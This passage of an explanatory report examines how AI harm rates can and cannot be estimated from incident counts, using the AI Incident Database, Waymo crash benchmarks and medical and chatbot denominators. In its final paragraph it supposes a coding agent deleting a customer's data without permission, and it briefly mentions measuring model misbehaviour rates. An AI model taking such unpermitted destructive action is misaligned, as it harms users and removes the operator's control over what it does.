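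The scorer still has to recognise the failure, and the more accurate versions need access to the model's internal activity, which outsiders rarely have for commercial models. The more basic limit is the single prompt. Let $\pi(x)$ be the share of traffic that consists of prompt $x$, and $p(x)$ the chance that the model fails on it. The overall failure rate is

$$h=\sum_x \pi(x)\,p(x).$$

The weighted method estimates one $p(x)$ and provides no information about $\pi(x)$. If every prompt had a one in ten million chance of causing failure, a developer could in principle measure that chance on any prompt. If instead one prompt in ten million always caused failure, the overall rate would be the same, but the estimate for almost every prompt would be zero.

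## What incident counts can and cannot say about risk

A developer can see in its own logs how often each kind of request occurs. Outsiders usually can't, so most of what the public knows about AI harms comes from counts of incidents that somebody noticed and reported. The AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn mainly from press coverage, held 1,200 incidents in October 2025 (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, 2026).

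The expected count is the product of three factors:

$$C = E\times h\times d.$$

Here $E$ is the exposure, $h$ is the harm rate and $d$ is the share of harms that someone detects and reports. The next table gives figures for a hypothetical chatbot over two years.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10 million | 30 million | × 3 |
| Harm rate | 0.02% | 0.01% | × 0.5 |
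| Harms | 2,000 | 3,000 | × 1.5 |
| Share of harms that someone reports | 6% | 8% | × 1.33 |
| Reported incidents | 120 | 240 | × 2 |

A newspaper's report that incidents had doubled and the company's reply that each conversation had become half as risky would both be true. Neither figure measures total harm, which rose by half.

Usage figures alone wouldn't show how much the harm rate changed. Dividing each count by the number of conversations gives 12 incidents per million in the first year and 8 in the second. This result is $h\times d$, the harm rate times the share of harms that people report, and it fell by only a third because people reported a larger share in the second year. But usage figures do let an analyst work out that the harm rate could have risen only if the share reported had fallen by more than a third. The analyst may be able to rule that out without knowing the share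 itself.

### How reactions to an incident change the count

An incident often changes what the operator, the users and the press do next, and each reaction affects later counts in its own way.

| Reaction | Exposure | Harm rate | Share of harms reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator withdraws a risky feature | Falls | Falls for the service that remains | Little change |
| The operator restricts who can use it | Falls | Usually falls, unless users find a way round | May fall if users move to products that nobody watches |
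| The operator searches its logs more closely | No change | No change at first | Rises |
| The press covers the incident | May rise or fall | May rise if people imitate it | Rises, then fades |

If a feature accounts for 5% of conversations and half of all harms, withdrawing it halves the harm count and lowers the service's overall harm rate by 47%. This is an improvement for users, but it is not evidence of a better model, because the other 95% of conversations are exactly as risky as before.

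A company that searches more closely and finds twice as many of its harms will report twice as many incidents, even if its product hasn't changed, and will look worse than a rival that didn't search. A regulator that punishes high counts therefore gives companies a reason to search less. Users who don't report harms also lower the count, and their silence is harder for an outsider to detect.

The AI Incident Database, which depends on press coverage, had 565 reports about 75 incidents with autonomous vehicles, so counting reports instead of incidents would mostly measure press attention. The reports also came 170 days late on average, so a recent month can look safe only because the articles about it haven't been published yet.

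### Treating incidents like an epidemic

Health agencies have a similar problem during an epidemic, when the number of recorded cases depends on how many people get tested. They often declare which phase an outbreak has reached instead of waiting for an exact rate. Abraham and colleagues propose six phases for AI incidents.

| Phase | Meaning |
|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | Nobody has recorded an incident, perhaps because nobody could detect one |
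| Rare occurrence | Incidents appear now and then, at a very low rate |
| Rapid expansion, unmitigated | Incidents grow faster than use of the system |
| Endemic, unmitigated | The rate is stable and high |
| Endemic, mitigated | Incidents continue, at a lower rate and with less severe harm |
| Rare, mitigated | Incidents are infrequent and mild because controls work |

The procedure first uses the dates of reports to estimate when incidents happened. It then divides the incident counts by a measure of exposure and adjusts for media attention. Fixed rules assign each month to a phase based on how high the result is and whether it is rising.

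To test this, the researchers chose autonomous vehicle collisions in California, which are better recorded than they would be by press coverage alone. Every company testing these vehicles on the state's public roads must report each collision within ten days and its autonomous miles every year. The researchers classified each month twice, once from the database's incidents and once from the state's collision reports.

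The two classifications agreed in 15.3% of months. Given how often each source produced each phase, chance alone would have given 9.7%. Cohen's kappa expresses the excess over chance as a share of the largest excess possible:

$$\kappa=\frac{0.153-0.097}{1-0.097}=0.062.$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, so the database gave almost no information about the phase in the state's records. The state's series had five abrupt changes and the database's had three, and only two of the dates coincided.

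Most of the disagreement comes from the 46 of the 85 compared months in which the database had no incidents. (The paper's stated dates, January 2019 to February 2025, span only 74 months.) Those 46 months therefore fell in the first phase, but no month did according to the state's reports. In the other 39 months, the sources agreed 13 times, when chance would have given about eight, so the database was a poor guide even when the press had covered something.

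The state's record isn't a pure measure of risk, though. Mileage figures were available only from December 2020 to November 2024, so the phases depend partly on raw counts, which rise when companies drive more. The database also includes crashes outside California and crashes of human-supervised Teslas, which may explain some of the mismatch. The number of incidents in the database stayed flat, but Abraham and colleagues found that incidents per mile fell. They attribute the incidents to more driving rather than greater danger, but chance could easily have produced the fall in the rate (p = 0.27).

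They propose that experts declare the phase, using the statistics as one input. To demonstrate this, they read the database's reports themselves, set aside the supervised Teslas and looked for turning points. They picked Waymo's first incident in California in 2016, the arrival of its competitor Cruise in 2022, and Cruise's exit after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in October 2023. They say this recovered two of the most important changes in the state's data.

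This is weak evidence for expert panels. The readers were the researchers themselves, who had analysed the state's data for the same paper, and nobody has tested whether an independent panel would choose the same dates. The researchers also assumed that developers rarely make their cars more dangerous, so the changes they found were in the amount of driving. Experts who know an industry may well be able to estimate exposure when nobody publishes it, but the demonstration is not evidence that they can estimate the harm rate.

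The second case, deepfakes, has no official record to check against. The researchers measured exposure by the popularity of eight software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, which is a weak measure of how many deepfakes people make. The adjusted series rose in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months. Under the six-phase rules, those months counted as "endemic, mitigated", but the researchers changed the label to "unmitigated" because no intervention had been shown to work. The rise remained under many changes to the settings, but the label a policymaker would act on depended on the researchers' judgement.

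### Driverless cars and the human benchmark

Public incident rates work best for driverless cars, because miles are a natural measure of exposure and the largest operator, Waymo, publishes them. Over 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026, Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, it reports a reduction of 95%.

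Waymo calculates the human benchmark from police records and mileage estimates for the counties where it operates, counting only passenger vehicles on surface streets. It then gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most. Finally, it adjusts for the 32% of injury crashes that people never report to the police. Without this last adjustment, the benchmark would be about 2.6 and the reduction 74%, so the adjustment increases the reduction but doesn't account for most of it.

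Place matters more, as the injury-crash rates per million miles show.

| City | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |

Waymo's San Francisco rate is only 66% below the Phoenix benchmark. The units must also match. A police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles on average, so comparing the number of Waymo vehicles in crashes per mile with the number of crashes per mile for human drivers would make Waymo look nearly twice as dangerous as it is.

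The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group, checked the record independently. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police than human drivers did, over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human one. Waymo had 81% fewer injury crashes overall, close to the company's own figure.

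The IIHS researchers had to decide which crashes a reasonable person would have reported, and they kept 22% of 736. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to apply a written version of that standard to the same kind of records, and it accepted 27%, including doubtful cases. If the extra crashes were spread evenly, the 68% reduction would shrink to about 60%. The conclusion would still hold, but the estimate depends on which crashes are counted, even when the mileage is exact.

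### What the operator still chooses

Waymo decides where and when its cars drive, so the 82% applies to the driving it chose. The cities in its comparison get little or no snow. Waymo acknowledges that crash rates are higher late at night and that it can't adjust for this, because the human mileage figures are annual averages.

Critics interviewed for *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) raise other objections. Henry Liu, an engineer at the University of Michigan, says that Waymo has driven mostly on streets with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or less. Leaving freeways out of the benchmark partly answers this objection, but the benchmark can still include surface roads with higher limits. Other critics point to the remote staff who help the cars, since nobody outside the company knows how often they step in. This affects whether the rate describes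 the cars alone or the cars and staff together, more than it affects whether the rate is correct.

A stronger objection is that about half of Waymo's miles in California are driven without passengers, so there are fewer people in the car to hurt. Jang found that someone was hurt in 28% of driverless crashes and 66% of crashes with human drivers, but in 44% of driverless crashes with a passenger on board. Empty cars therefore explain about 42% of that gap in severity, although trips with passengers may also differ in route and time of day. Waymo's best reply is that crashes in which an airbag went off in any vehicle are also down 82%, and its own airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside.

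Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon, wants companies to "reset the odometer" after major software updates, because miles driven on old software are weak evidence about the new software's safety. If an update made Waymo's cars as dangerous as the human benchmark, they would have seven or eight injury crashes in two million miles instead of one or two. Waymo drives millions of miles a week, so a decline that large should show up quickly. But an analyst would need about 245 million miles on the new version to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% rise in the injury-crash rate at the 5% significance level. That is nearly Waymo's entire record, so pooling mileage across versions can easily hide a moderate decline in safety.

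Waymo's cars have been in too few fatal crashes to show whether they are safer than human drivers. At about 127 million miles, they had been in two, without being directly responsible for either, while American drivers average about one death per 80 million miles. One researcher told Zipper that this gives Waymo the higher death rate, but a fleet exactly as safe as the average driver would have two or more fatal crashes over that distance 47% of the time. Koopman estimates that a clear comparison needs around two billion miles.

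Pauses in service also affect the incident record. Waymo began offering freeway trips to passengers in California in November 2025. It stopped them in May 2026 after cars drove into closed construction zones, and gradually brought them back from late July (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). On November 5, three cars entered another closure, and the next day one tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on November 11, and the company then paused driverless freeway rides in every market.

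None of this changes the 82% figure, because the comparison covers only surface streets and Waymo says the November incidents caused no collisions or injuries. A regulator can call freeway driving an "imminent hazard" while the published injury rate stays excellent, because the two concern different roads and events.

The freeway incidents don't yield a useful rate. In *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Potter mentions a federal recall report from June that described more than a dozen incursions into closed work zones. That count should be divided by the number of work zones the cars encountered, not the miles they drove. A dozen failures would be much more alarming in 50 encounters than in 50,000. A rate calculated up to the pause would also tend to be too high, as with any rollout that halts after incidents. Driving after the pause will involve changed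 software under new conditions.

### What counts can show without mileage

Companies must report crashes to the federal government but not miles, and Waymo's competitors don't volunteer them. An analyst can still compare two kinds of crash within one fleet. If $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the two counts, then

$$\frac{C_1}{C_2}=\frac{E\,h_1\,d_1}{E\,h_2\,d_2}=\frac{h_1}{h_2}\quad\text{if } d_1=d_2.$$

The exposure cancels, and so does the reporting share if both kinds are equally likely to enter the record.

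Jang used this idea for the more serious rear-end crashes. Human drivers hit the car in front about as often as another driver hits them from behind, so the ratio of the first to the second is 1. For driverless cars, it was 0.12. This suggests they rarely run into the car in front, but the ratio would also be low if they braked so abruptly that other drivers hit them more often. The ratio doesn't distinguish between these explanations or show whether driverless cars have fewer crashes overall.

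Even these comparisons depend on how companies fill in the forms. Waymo records a driverless car as having no operator, while Cruise recorded a remote one. A search for crashes with "no operator" between 2021 and 2024 therefore finds 455 Waymo incidents and one from another company. Tows are also a poor measure of severity, because they reflect the company's recovery policy. In 791 crashes only the automated car was towed, against 159 in which the other vehicle was. Jang explains that fleets collect any car that can't resume driving itself, however light the damage.

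### General-purpose AI has no agreed exposure

A chatbot's exposure could be measured in users, conversations, replies or hours of use, but companies rarely publish any of these figures for the product and period that an incident count covers. They are able to measure exposure, as OpenAI did when its deployment simulations produced misbehaviour rates per 100,000 replies. But those rates come from a judge reading a defined set of traffic, so an outsider can't apply them to incidents reported in the press.

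Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, describes the same gap for deepfakes and hiring. Nobody records how many deepfakes people create. Nearly all of the largest American companies use software to track job applicants, but calculating a rate of hiring discrimination requires the number of decisions that AI influences, which employers don't have to disclose.

In medicine, a harm rate has several reasonable denominators. Santoro lists model outputs, decisions in which a clinician responds to an output, and patient encounters in which a model is active. A hospital with 1,000 AI-assisted stays might have 300 outputs and five decisions informed by them per stay. Ten harms would then be 1% of stays, 0.2% of decisions or 0.003% of outputs. If the hospital installed a second model that ran in the background, doubling the number of outputs and changing nothing else, the rate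 per output would halve. The rate per decision is harder to dilute, but most hospitals' records don't yet mark which decisions AI informed.

### Detecting a harm nobody expected

Medicine and aviation have long used adverse-event reporting, in which manufacturers, doctors, pilots and others report harms and near misses to a central body. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues argue for a similar system for AI, because some harms appear only after release and developers know more about them than regulators do.

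Missing exposure data hardly matters for finding rare harms. If a failure happens once in a million conversations, a test of 10,000 conversations before release has a 1% chance of including it. After 100 million real conversations, the failure will have happened about 100 times. Even if people report only 3% of those cases, there is a 95% chance of at least one report. One well-documented report is enough to establish that the failure can happen.

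Incident reports can't show how often a harm happens, because nobody knows what share of cases people report. A lack of reports is also weak evidence that the harm is rare if few people would recognise it or know where to report it.

Researchers disagree about how much companies should have to report. Abraham and colleagues would extend the EU's reporting duty to all types of incident, with deadlines from 24 hours for the most severe to 15 days for the mildest. Gailmard and colleagues would at first require reports only for narrowly defined, severe events and leave the rest voluntary, since broad or vague duties can discourage reporters or overwhelm the system with poor reports. The narrow duty is better for estimating a rate because it can bring the share of incidents reported close to 100% for one kind of harm, whereas under a broad duty that share is unknown and varies by type of harm.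 Voluntary reports can still reveal new problems.

### What reporting rules require

California requires companies testing autonomous vehicles to report both collisions and miles driven. The federal order, in force since 2021, requires only crash reports, so its data alone can't give a crash rate. The government wrote the order mainly to find defects and enforce recalls. A 2025 amendment raised the reporting threshold for minor damage, so a fall in the federal count after that date could come from the new rule. IIHS wants the government to make every operator disclose its miles, and Waymo supports stronger reporting requirements, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026).

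For other AI systems, the EU's AI Act provides for companies to notify regulators of serious incidents. Santoro wrote in April 2026 that those provisions would take effect that August, and that US states including New York and Colorado were enacting their own reporting requirements that year. According to Santoro, neither the EU's provisions nor the federal rules then being prepared for medical devices had yet solved the problem of the missing denominator.

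A rule modelled on California's would require companies to report one type of severe harm together with how much the system was used. For example, a company could have to report every confirmed case in which a coding agent deleted a customer's data without permission, along with the number of agent sessions in the same period, broken down by model version. It would also need to state what share of sessions it reviewed and how it chose them, because otherwise it could lower its published rate by reviewing fewer sessions.
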